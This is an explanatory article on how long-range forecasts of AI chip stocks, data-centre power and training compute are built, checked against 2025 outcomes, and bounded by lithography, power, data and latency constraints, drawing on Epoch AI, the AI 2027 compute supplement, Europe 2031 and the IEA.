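# Margins and worst-case bounds in long-range forecasts of AI compute and deployment

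## What forecasts, upper bounds and safety margins are

Long-range forecasts of AI compute are estimates of how many specialised AI chips the world will have installed some years from now, how much electricity those chips will draw and how many AI systems they will run. Companies, electricity planners, engineers and regulators use these estimates to decide how much to build, buy or allow for. Because the estimates can be far off, many of them aim above or below the central estimate, and the difference is a safety margin.

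A planner might have to decide in 2026 how much electrical capacity Europe should have ready for AI data centres in 2031. Power lines and data centres take years to build, so waiting for better information in effect means building less. A company ordering chips and an engineer who sets the number of digits in an AI agent's identifier are in much the same position.

### From a forecast to a planning requirement

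The planner starts from a central forecast, meaning the forecaster's median or best single estimate. For example, the *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, a scenario project on Europe's place in AI, projects almost 21 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centres in Europe by 2031, out of about 370 GW worldwide. For the European figure, the project added up known and announced data centres and assumed that companies would build most of them. Forecasters more commonly start by extending the trend. *AI in 2030*, a report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, describes measuring recent growth, looking into its causes, and assuming that it will continue unless there is some obvious obstacle.

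A single figure gives no hint of how wrong it may be. The statistician Chris Chatfield recommends supplementing it with a prediction interval, which Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, defines as a lower and an upper limit between which the future value should lie with a stated probability. Suppose a forecaster puts a 90% interval of 7 to 63 GW around the 21 GW for Europe, with a 5% chance of an outcome beyond either end. (This interval is invented, as are the margins worked out from it.)

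The planner then picks a planning requirement, the quantity that the grid should be able to handle. The safety margin is the ratio of that requirement to the central forecast, or the difference between them. If the forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, building for 37 GW gives a margin of 1.75 and leaves a one-in-five chance of falling short. Building for 63 GW gives a margin of 3 and leaves a one-in-twenty chance. Forecasters can calculate those odds, but the choice between the two requirements depends on the costs of a shortage and a surplus. Safety teams at AI companies use "safety margin" slightly differently, to mean the gap between the test result that triggers a warning and the result they consider dangerous.

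This kind of interval covers only one date. A planner who needs enough capacity in every year up to 2031 runs a larger risk than any single year's interval implies, because the outcome could fall outside the interval in any of those years. The stated probability also assumes that the forecaster has the right model, which is rarely certain. In a study cited by Chatfield, David Draper compared the actual oil price in 1990 with forecasts from ten plausible models fitted to data up to 1980. None of the ten forecast intervals contained the actual price. Only about 20% of the total uncertainty was the kind forecasters normally count, which is uncertainty about the outcome if the chosen model is true.

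A scenario shows what would follow from a set of assumptions, and usually carries no probability. The IPCC (2023), the United Nations panel on climate science, describes scenarios as based on consistent assumptions about driving forces such as prices and technological change, and calls them "neither predictions nor forecasts". Europe 2031 presents two scenarios. In the default scenario, Europe ends up with slightly more than 5% of the world's AI compute. In the other, Europe adopts a much more ambitious policy and reaches 15%, which works out at about 56 GW.

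The 56 GW figure is not a worst case for the grid, because it lies inside the invented interval and nothing in the scenario rules out a higher one. The project changed Europe's share but kept the world total fixed, on the grounds that chip factories are already running close to capacity. A planner worried about extremes would have to ask what happens if both are high, which this scenario doesn't cover.

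The same document often contains both forecasts and scenarios. In *Compute Forecast*, the supplement on computing power to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) projects that the world's AI compute will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, and describes this projection as relatively independent of the story. The later sections, on how a leading company would use its chips, are "far more conditional" on the rapid progress that the story assumes. The tenfold rise can serve as a central forecast, but anyone citing a figure from the later sections needs to state the assumption of rapid progress.

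An upper bound is a value that the outcome cannot exceed while a named constraint holds. For example, making the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. Europe 2031 assumes there will be about 700 of these machines by 2031, enough in theory to produce 780–870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards. It then supposes that only half of their capacity goes into AI chips, which gives 390–430 GW, and calls this a conservative upper bound. This lower range is partly a scenario, because it no longer holds if chipmakers use more than half of the capacity for AI. The higher range is a firmer bound, and it applies to Europe because no region can install more chips than the world makes. But 870 GW is about forty times the forecast for Europe, so it is of little help to European planners.

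### Units of compute and power

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of operations done each second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, by Dean's figures. A job of 10^26 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s about twelve days at full speed, but chips never run at full speed for long. At 40% of full speed, the utilisation Dean assumes for training runs, the same job would take about 29 days.

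Since chips differ in speed, forecasters convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Dean multiplies operations by the number of bits they handle before comparing chips. The two methods usually give similar answers, because a chip's speed usually halves when the numbers double in length. Both methods use chip specifications, and real performance can differ.

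The best unit also depends on the type of work. Training changes a model's weights, the numerical values inside it, while inference uses the finished weights to answer new input, as SemiAnalysis' *AI inference* explains. H100-equivalents suit training better because inference also depends on how fast chips can read their memory and communicate with one another. Dean switches to memory speed when he estimates how many AI research agents a company could run. The choice of unit can change the measured growth rate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for inference by AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which computing power measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. The choice of unit will matter more as inference takes a larger part of the market. S&P Global (2026) projects that infrastructure revenue from inference will overtake revenue from training and fine-tuning in 2027.

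Gigawatts measure capacity, the power a data centre can draw at one moment, and terawatt-hours (TWh) measure the energy it uses over a period. A data centre with one gigawatt of capacity uses 8.76 TWh if it runs at full load for all 8,760 hours of a year, and about 5.3 TWh at an average load of 60%. Grid planners need the capacity figure to size power lines and the energy figure to estimate how much fuel or wind the year will take.

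A power estimate also depends on which equipment the forecaster has counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the draw of the chips it tracks at over 10 GW, before any allowance for the buildings around them. For all chips sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI gives about 30 GW, having multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other overhead. Two people quoting these figures could believe they disagreed about the number of chips. The 30 GW is also a maximum, which would be reached only if every chip ran at full power at the same time.

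Newer chips do more work per watt, so AI compute grows faster when measured in H100-equivalents (H100e) than in gigawatts. In Dean's projection, the world's stock rises from 8.5 million H100e in 2024 to 100 million in 2027, nearly twelvefold, while the power it needs rises from 9 to 62 GW, about sevenfold. The choice of unit also changes countries' shares. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI compute at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. Converting between the two units requires knowing which chips are involved and when their owners bought them.

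### How errors multiply

A stock that grows by a factor *g* each year reaches *S × g^h* after *h* years, where *S* is today's stock. An error in *S* causes the same proportional error in the forecast at any horizon, while an error in *g* compounds every year.

Europe 2031 gives two growth rates for AI compute, 3.4x a year historically and about 2.2x today. Imagine two forecasters who agree that the stock is 30 GW now. One extends the historical rate and the other the current one:

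| Years ahead | At 2.2x a year (GW) | At 3.4x a year (GW) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 102 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 145 | 347 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 319 | 1,179 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 703 | 4,009 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 1,546 | 13,631 | 8.8 |

Suppose two forecasts start from the same stock of AI compute, but one has it doubling every ten and a half months (about 2.2x a year) and the other every seven (about 3.3x a year). They differ by a factor of about 1.5 after one year and about 7 after five. Both rates are plausible, since Epoch AI has put growth since 2022 at about 3.3x a year and its report on 2030 projects 2.3x. Its more recent figure, for the computing power added each quarter since 2024, is about 2.5x.

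Both columns end far above the 870 GW that the lithography machines could produce by 2031, so at least one assumption must change. Europe 2031 changes the growth rate, which falls to 1.25x by 2031 in its forecast. An upper bound is most useful to a forecaster for showing the date by which a trend must have slowed, even if it cannot show when the slowdown starts.

Uncertainty about today's stock looks small compared with uncertainty about the growth rate. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's sales database reach about 1.5x either side of the median, and an error of 1.5x in the starting stock is still 1.5x five years later. Ordinary good and bad years also matter less than a wrong growth rate, because they partly cancel. If each year's growth departed from the trend by a typical factor of 1.5, independently of the year before, the typical error after five years would be about 2.5x. The logarithm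 of that error grows with the square root of the number of years, whereas the logarithm of the error from a wrong growth rate grows in proportion to the number of years. Chatfield warns that the square-root rule is exact only for a random walk, a series that moves by independent steps, and can be seriously wrong for other series. A forecaster who is unsure of the growth rate and widens an interval by that rule will make it too narrow.

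For these reasons, it makes sense to state margins as ratios and measure errors on a logarithmic scale. If the outcome is 100 GW, forecasts of 50 GW and 200 GW are both wrong by a factor of two, and the logarithm of forecast over outcome has the same size for each. Measured in gigawatts, the second error is twice the first. The invented European interval is also lopsided in gigawatts, reaching 14 GW below the central forecast and 42 GW above it, but it extends by a factor of three each way.

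Chatfield notes that taking logarithms often makes the errors of steadily growing series more symmetric, and that an interval calculated in logarithms keeps its probability when converted back to ordinary units. The mean does not convert back in the same way. With a median of 21 GW and an interval from 7 to 63 GW, the mean is about 26 GW on the bell-curve assumption. Two forecasters could therefore both report "the expected figure" and differ by about a quarter because one gave the median and the other gave the mean.

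### Worst cases on either side

Chatfield describes a sales manager who asks for one target figure because a range is awkward to handle. A single figure doesn't remove the risk of paying to keep excess stock or losing sales to a shortage. A grid planner faces similar risks. Too little capacity leaves finished data centres waiting for power, while too much leaves substations and power plants that other customers may have to pay for. Shortages also affect people other than the buyer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that scarce compute will raise the price of the most capable models, while everyday users move to smaller and cheaper ones. A "worst case" therefore needs to specify the planner and the loss it refers to.

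Four groups of planners rely on margins in this field, and they worry about different errors. Compute buyers have to commit money to chips and buildings before the customers arrive. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast has the company's data-centre capacity rising from 1.9 GW in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Grid planners work from fast-growing lists of proposed data centres, but not all of the projects will go ahead, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Protocol designers, who set the length of the addresses and identifiers that machines use, can build in far larger margins because each extra bit doubles the number available. Four extra bits would more than cover the 8.8-fold gap between the two forecasters. Regulators and safety teams choose thresholds for closer scrutiny, and a fixed threshold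 can cover many more models over time than it did at first. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have used more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030.

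## Projecting the world's stock of AI chips

All of these planners depend on an estimate of how many AI chips the world will have. Dean's forecast for AI 2027 is worth examining closely because he published each step of the calculation and the first year of the forecast is now over.

### From factory output to a stock of chips

Dean multiplies two growth rates. Each year, chips do about 1.35 times as much work per unit of area, and manufacturers produce about 1.65 times as much chip area. The product is 2.2, and Dean uses 2.25. At that rate, a stock of 10 million H100e in March 2025 grows to about 93 million by December 2027. Dean's year-by-year table ends slightly higher, at 100 million.

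Dean measures output by area because a factory processes silicon wafers of a fixed size, and a bigger chip takes up more of each wafer. Nvidia's Rubin chip, which he expected to be the standard in 2027, should perform six times as many operations per second as the H100. It also has 2.4 times the area, so the gain per unit of area is only 2.5x over three years. That is 1.35x a year, the same as the historical trend Epoch AI measured.

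| Dean's projection | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area made (millions of H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Performance per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Output in the year (million H100e) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock at year end (million H100e) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Power needed (GW) | 5 | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |

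Area times performance gives each year's output. In 2025, for example, 9 million H100-sized chips at 1.22 times the H100's performance come to 11 million H100e. The stock is roughly the running total of output minus the chips that have worn out or become obsolete, which Dean assumes happens after about four years.

The AI 2027 scenario slightly raises the figure of 2.4 for 2027. Dean assumes that AI systems will by then be helping companies design specialised chips, and says the ordinary trend would give 2.2. At 2.2, the stock at the end of 2027 would be about 95 million H100e, so the assumption adds about 5% to the stock.

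Growth in chip area depends on three inputs: wafers, packaging and memory. Wafers looked plentiful. Dean estimates that in 2023 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could have made about 70 million H100-sized chips on its two most advanced processes, and that AI used only 3% of this capacity. The 25 million such chips he projects for 2027 would use about 36% of it, even if TSMC added no capacity. He expects wafers to become the limit after 2027, when growth in chip production would fall from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year.

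Packaging and memory were scarcer. Advanced packaging joins a processor to its memory through very dense connections. TSMC reportedly expanded its packaging capacity 2.5x from 2023 to 2024, and planned to expand it 1.6x a year through 2026. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks memory chips to feed data to the processor quickly. HBM producers also expanded about 2.5x in 2024, and the largest, SK Hynix, projected that demand would then grow 1.6x.

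Dean expects both industries to beat these plans and double their raw capacity each year. He then divides this factor of two by 1.2, because newer products are harder to make. Memory stacks, for example, are going from 8 layers to 12 and then 16, and more complicated processes usually produce a smaller share of working chips. The result is 1.67, which Dean rounds to 1.65. Since packaging and memory grow at the same rate in his model, and wafers aren't yet a constraint, chip production also grows by a factor of 1.65 each year.

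The two adjustments nearly cancel, so Dean's estimate is very close to the 1.6x that the companies announced. But neither adjustment has much evidence behind it, and the result is sensitive to both. If capacity doubles and the difficulty discount is unnecessary, AI compute grows 2.7x a year and reaches about 154 million H100e by December 2027. If the companies only meet their plans and the discount still applies, it grows 1.8x a year and reaches about 50 million.

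Dean's rate was close to the longer-term trend that Epoch AI found for Nvidia's chips, whose total computing power had grown about 2.3x a year since 2019. Growth across all manufacturers had been faster since 2022, at 3.3x a year, so Dean was in effect assuming that the surge after ChatGPT's release would fade.

He seems to have picked the right bottlenecks. In its 2026 report, the IEA says it expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least until the end of 2027. Enverus, an energy data company, names advanced packaging as the main near-term limit on AI chips.

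### Checking the forecast against 2025

Dean projected a stock of 18 million H100e for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then. If chips take three months to go from sale to use, about 16 million of these were running at the end of the year, and if they take six months, about 12 million were.

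The delay between sale and operation is uncertain. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, put its installation time at about three months in May 2025 and at "within weeks" later that year. But Nvidia can record a sale when it ships chips to a server manufacturer, before a data centre receives them. Dean calculated his stock by adding up yearly shipments, so his forecast is more comparable to the 20 million chips sold, and it was about 10% too low. The number of chips in operation is a better measure of how much compute AI companies could use, and Dean's forecast exceeded that number by between 12% and 50%.

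The count of chips sold is itself an estimate, because most manufacturers don't publish unit sales. Epoch AI's *Methodology* splits Nvidia's AI hardware revenue among chip generations using the company's comments to investors, then divides by estimated prices. For Google's chips, it first estimates what Google pays Broadcom, which supplies them. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts.

Nvidia's disclosures have allowed one check of this method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell-generation chips by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimated 2.54 million, about 15% fewer. For the older Hopper generation, the model estimated 4.3 million, compared with Huang's 4 million. Errors of this size could explain the whole gap between Dean's 18 million and Epoch AI's 20 million.

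The close match is also partly luck. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, which implies about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024. Dean's starting figure of 8.5 million was too high by Epoch AI's count, but he projected growth of only 2.1x instead of 3x, and the two errors offset each other.

Most of the initial difference between Dean's and Epoch AI's totals comes from older chips. Epoch AI's figures imply sales of about 4.9 million H100e in 2024, close to Dean's 5 million. But Dean assumed that 2 million H100e already existed before 2023, while Epoch AI's data start in 2022 for Nvidia and later for other manufacturers. Additions to the stock are therefore a better test than the total. Dean projected additions of 11 million H100e in 2025, and Epoch AI's figures imply about 13 million, or 20% more.

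The forecast was much further off for electricity. Dean projected that the world's AI chips would need 15 GW at the end of 2025, about half of Epoch AI's estimate of 30 GW. Most of the gap comes from the power per chip rather than the number of chips. Dean's figures imply 0.83 kilowatts per H100e, including cooling and other overhead, while Epoch AI's imply 1.5 kilowatts.

The 1.5-kilowatt figure is also uncertain. The 30 GW includes a 2.5x allowance for overhead, but the documentation for Epoch AI's sales database gives roughly 2x as typical, which would lower the total to 24 GW. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025 into about 1.7 million H100e, or 1.1 kilowatts each, though OpenAI's chips are probably newer and more efficient than average. Even so, all of these figures are above Dean's, and a grid planner who had relied on his forecast would have prepared too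 little power even though its chip count was nearly right.

Spending has also run ahead of the forecast. Dean projected $600 billion for AI data centres in 2026, but Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year.

Dean projected the leading company's share more accurately, at an average of 1 million H100e during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 400,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later, which is consistent with an average of roughly 1 million.

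The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, judged compute growth to be "mostly on pace" with the forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The possible exception is the largest training run, since the group's best guess is that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The group calls its uncertainty about this "extremely wide" because companies keep such details secret.

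The group's overall grade was lower, with progress across all the subjects it scored running at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. That figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. When the group instead averaged the 15 individual predictions, 7 of which concerned compute, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. Compute therefore seems to have stayed closer to the forecast than most other subjects did, although the forecasters were scoring their own predictions.

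### What 2026 adds

Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, which suggests that Dean's numbers for 2026 and 2027 are too low. Growth shows signs of having slowed over that period, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in volume.

If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times the 13 million H100e sold in 2025, the total sold will reach about 53 million by the end of 2026, compared with 40 million in Dean's table. If sales grew by the same factor again in 2027, the total would reach about 136 million by the end of that year, compared with 100 million in the table. Both figures are extrapolations, and the second assumes that packaging and memory suppliers can keep up with another year of such growth.

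Individual manufacturers' sales can grow even faster. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e. Dean estimates that the whole world produced that much in 2023. But quarterly figures jump when a manufacturer switches to a new generation of chips, so a doubling like this is a poor basis for projecting growth over several years.

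### How the forecasts for 2030 changed

Europe 2031 reports that the AI Futures Project projected in 2025 that global AI compute would reach 435 GW by 2030. An earlier draft of Europe 2031's forecast gives a newer figure of 300 GW, attributed to the AI Futures Project's forthcoming AI 2030 scenario. The final version, dated June 2026, omits this figure and says only that the group's forthcoming work also expects slower growth. The 300 GW figure is therefore second-hand and may change.

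The AI Futures Project cut its forecast by about a third, but expected growth fell by more because the starting point had also risen. Going from Dean's 15 GW at the end of 2025 to 435 GW in 2030 would take a 29-fold increase, or 1.96x a year, while going from the 30 GW that Europe 2031 now uses to 300 GW would take a tenfold increase, or about 1.6x a year.

Europe 2031 attributes the slowdown mainly to bottlenecks in lithography. Dean had already expected wafers to limit production after 2027, and his written assumptions imply much less than 435 GW. If chip area grows 1.25x a year after 2027, while performance per unit of area keeps improving 1.35x and energy efficiency 1.26x, the world's AI chips need only about 245 GW by 2030. The 435 GW figure must therefore come from faster growth after 2027 than Dean's text describes, or from a different way of counting power.

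The draft shows that Europe 2031 based its own forecast of about 370 GW for 2031 on the AI Futures Project's numbers, so it isn't independent support for the 300 GW. The project fitted a logistic curve to those numbers and read off the next year, which gave 373 GW. A logistic curve rises almost exponentially at first, then flattens as it approaches a ceiling. Such curves are hard to fit before the flattening is visible, because quite different ceilings can match the early years about equally well. Extending the curve by only one year limits the error from the fit, but any error in the 300 GW carries over.

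Other forecasters use different starting points. Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026) projects half as much capacity as the draft, but starts from only 2.3 GW in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 is thirteen times that, so Structure Research must be leaving out most of the places where AI chips now run. The 66-fold growth it projects can't be compared with Europe 2031's figures, because part of it may come from AI moving into the kind of data centre the firm counts.

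Enverus's base case forecasts that annual AI chip production will rise from 1.2 GW in 2023 to 25 GW in 2030. These figures appear to cover only the chips' own power, since Dean's numbers imply that the chips made in 2023 needed about 2.6 GW including cooling and other overhead. With similar overhead, 25 GW of chips would need 50 to 63 GW of data-centre capacity. Europe 2031's draft adds 73 GW between 2030 and 2031, which is more than Enverus's base case would require but close to what Enverus's high scenario of 35 GW would require.

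### Why the IEA's figure is lower

The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. Its 2025 report gave almost the same projection, 945 TWh, according to *Supply Capacity Model*, a compilation of forecasts for chips and electricity. The 950 TWh is equivalent to an average draw of 108 GW and covers all data centres, including those that store files and run websites, whereas the AI Futures Project's 300 GW is for AI alone.

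Part of the gap comes from comparing capacity with consumption. At an average load of 60%, AI data centres with 300 GW of capacity would draw 180 GW and use about 1,580 TWh over the year, which is still well above the IEA's total.

The gap is wider still because the IEA's figure includes data centres that don't focus on AI. The agency expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, and its 2025 figures put an upper bound on the result. Consumption by all data centres rose 17% in 2025, or by about 70 TWh. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose 50%, so a third of what they used that year was new. Unless other data centres cut their use, that third was at most about 70 TWh, which limits the AI-focused total to about 210 TWh. Tripling that gives 630 TWh in 2030, an average draw of 72 GW.

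| Comparison for 2030 | AI Futures Project, via Europe 2031 (GW) | IEA (GW) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capacity against average draw of all data centres | 300 | 108 | 2.8 |
| Average draw, at 60% load for AI | 180 | 108 | 1.7 |
| Average draw of AI data centres only | 180 | 72 at most | 2.5 at least |

Timing accounts for a little more. If the 300 GW is a year-end figure, the average stock during 2030 is smaller, and some of the newest chips will still be waiting for installation. Allowing for both would bring the last ratio down to around two. To remove the gap through utilisation alone, AI data centres would have to run at an average of 24% of their capacity, which is hard to square with a shortage of chips. (Utilisation here means electrical load. Dean's 40% for training runs is the share of a chip's maximum operations, and a chip that performs 40% of them can draw far more than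 40% of its rated power.)

The remaining disagreement is about growth. The IEA expects AI's electricity use to triple in five years, while the draft figures imply that AI capacity will grow tenfold. Europe 2031 and the AI Futures Project mainly consider how many chips factories can make. The IEA also considers grid connections, electrical equipment and finance, and says that bottlenecks have made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. Both forecasts could be right for a while if companies bought chips faster than they could power them, but few companies would keep doing this for years.

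The IEA's projection requires growth to slow soon. Tripling in five years means consumption grows by an average of 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. If it rises 50% again in 2026, it can grow only about 19% a year after that. The agency's satellite tracking shows that the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled their capacity in 18 months, or about 2.1x a year. These are the newest sites, so they grow faster than AI data centres overall, and they can take time to fill with servers. Still, the satellite data and Epoch AI's sales figures make the higher forecasts look more plausible for 2026 and 2027. They are much weaker evidence about 2030, because the forecasters all expect growth to slow and disagree about when.

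### How the forecasters describe their uncertainty

Few of these forecasts come with a probability.

| Forecast | Central figure | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Dean | 100 million H100e by the end of 2027 | Labels the projection "uncertain but informed" and gives no interval |
| Europe 2031 | About 370 GW in 2031 | Describes possible errors in its list of European data centres, but gives no interval for the world |
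| IEA | 950 TWh in 2030 | Discusses a possible higher case after 2030, without a probability |
| Enverus | 25 GW of chips made a year by 2030 | Gives a scenario range of 18 to 35 GW |

Enverus doesn't give a probability for its range, so a planner can't tell whether production would fall outside it one time in three or one time in fifty. Epoch AI publishes 90% intervals, but those in its sales database are for chips that companies have already sold.

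An earlier Epoch AI estimate, recorded in *Supply Capacity Model*, puts the stock available for training in 2030 at 20 million to 400 million H100e, with a median of 100 million. The top of that range is twenty times the bottom. Even if the true figure falls within the range, a planner who uses the median could be too low by a factor of four or too high by a factor of five.

The spread between forecasters is a poor substitute for an uncertainty interval. Forecasts of AI capacity in 2030 range from Structure Research's 150 GW to the AI Futures Project's original 435 GW, a factor of about three. But the forecasters count different things, and the AI Futures Project has apparently abandoned the highest figure. Some of the forecasts also share data, as Europe 2031 does with the AI Futures Project, so they could all be wrong in the same direction.

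## Upper bounds from factories, power and money

Planners who can't get a probability from a forecaster can at least work out the most compute the world could produce. This means choosing an input that AI compute requires, estimating how much of it could exist by a given date, and converting that amount into chips or gigawatts. The estimate and the conversion both involve guesswork, so the upper bound is uncertain too.

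### The lithography bound

One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the EUV lithography machines that print chip circuits, so their supply is a natural place to look for an upper bound. In a March 2026 interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel estimated how many machines it takes to produce a gigawatt's worth of Nvidia's Rubin chips. The processors need about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and each wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. Another 6,000 wafers from an older process and 170,000 wafers of memory bring the total to roughly 2 million passes, about 40% of them for memory.

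Patel assumes that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which gives about 590,000 passes a year. At that rate, making one gigawatt of chips a year takes 3.4 machines, which he rounds to 3.5.

Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 of these machines. Patel expected ASML to make about 70 more in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to 100 in 2030, which would bring the total to about 700 by the end of the decade. If all of them were used only for AI chips, they could produce 200 GW of chips a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would require about a quarter of that output.

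The 200 GW is a yearly figure, whereas the 780–870 GW that Europe 2031 derives from Patel's estimate is the total made from 2026 onwards. The two are consistent. If the number of machines grew steadily from 250–300 at the start of 2026 to 700 at the end of 2031, they could make 814 to 857 GW of chips in those six years. But with the four-year lifetime that Dean assumes, only the chips made from 2028 onwards, about 640 GW, would still be running at the end of 2031.

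Europe 2031's lower range of 390–430 GW depends on AI getting only half of the EUV machines' capacity, and it could get more. Patel says Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, and his interviewer recalled a SemiAnalysis projection that Nvidia would have around 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity in 2027. If AI took 70% of all EUV capacity, the total would be about 550 to 610 GW.

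The number of wafers per hour is a bigger source of uncertainty. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* on the SemiWiki forum, user nl pointed out that ASML's specifications for two recent models give about 165 and 220 wafers an hour, two to three times Patel's figure. The commenter, who claims no expertise in the industry, estimated that the limit at those speeds would be more like 400–500 GW a year. They suggested that the figures may differ because the specifications assume a certain dose of light per wafer, and a factory that uses a higher dose will process fewer wafers an hour. Patel said he was ignoring future improvements in speed to keep the calculation simple.

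The 200 GW figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the machines could make in 2030, but it isn't a safe upper bound. A planner who needs a figure that the outcome almost certainly won't exceed should allow for at least 400 GW.

### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

AI companies need more than lithography. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a single training run each of four constraints would allow by 2030. Training compute had been growing about 4x a year. At that rate, the largest run would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4.

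| Constraint | Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100e | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Delays in passing data between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

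Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100s with a power capacity of 27 MW. The run would be 5,000 times larger than Llama's, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 GW.

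US data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024. That would reach about 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15% a year, and uses other than AI would need 60 GW of it. If one company had a third of the remaining 30 GW and used 80% of its share for training, it could put about 8 GW into a single run. Uncertainty about each of these inputs gives a range of 2–45 GW.

That estimate now looks low. Epoch AI later put the world's AI chips at about 30 GW at the end of 2025, the same as the study's figure for the US alone in 2030. Europe and China have only about a sixth of the world total, so most of it is probably in the US. The two figures may not cover the same equipment, but the US seems to have reached most of the AI capacity that the study allowed for 2030 about five years early.

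The estimate for a single site has held up better. The largest AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, has a capacity of about 950 MW, according to Epoch AI, and the record capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that trend continued, the largest site would reach 5 GW in mid-2028. The largest project that Epoch AI lists for that date is a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, due to reach 2.3 GW in May 2028.

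Epoch AI assumed that chip production would grow 30% to 100% a year, in line with advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. The 20–400 million H100e in the table are the chips available for one training run, after subtracting those used by other companies and for inference. The median is 100 million, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

Epoch AI also calculated that if TSMC used all of its most advanced capacity for AI chips until 2030, with no shortage of packaging or memory, training runs of 10^30 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP would be possible. This is much closer to a true upper bound than the range in the table, which reflects what suppliers seemed likely to provide.

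Data has the widest range. Epoch AI measures it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. It assumes developers follow the "Chinchilla" rule of 20 tokens for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a dataset of *D* tokens supports a run of about 0.3 × *D*² FLOP. A 50-fold range in tokens therefore becomes a roughly 2,500-fold range in compute. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens, more than the 500 trillion that Epoch AI estimates are on the indexed web. Images, video and text written by AI models could make up the difference, though Epoch AI left AI-written text out of its estimate because the evidence was mixed.

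Latency matters because a model trains on data in batches and has to finish one before starting the next. Suppose a company trains a model in data centres linked by an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. Signals travel through fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so coordinating the sites takes 110 milliseconds per batch. A 300-day run has time for about 240 million batches. At 60 million tokens per batch, that allows 6 × 10^31 FLOP, 300 times the size of the run that Epoch AI was testing. Delays between chips inside a data centre are shorter but occur many more times per batch, and they produce the slightly lower range in the table.

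Taking the four constraints together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit, followed by chips.

Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, again found no compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030. It projected that the largest models would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, in clusters costing about $200 billion. Epoch was less worried about data, since developers were increasingly using compute to generate training material for reasoning models. It gave more weight to investors losing confidence and to tight regulation, alongside shortages of chips and energy.

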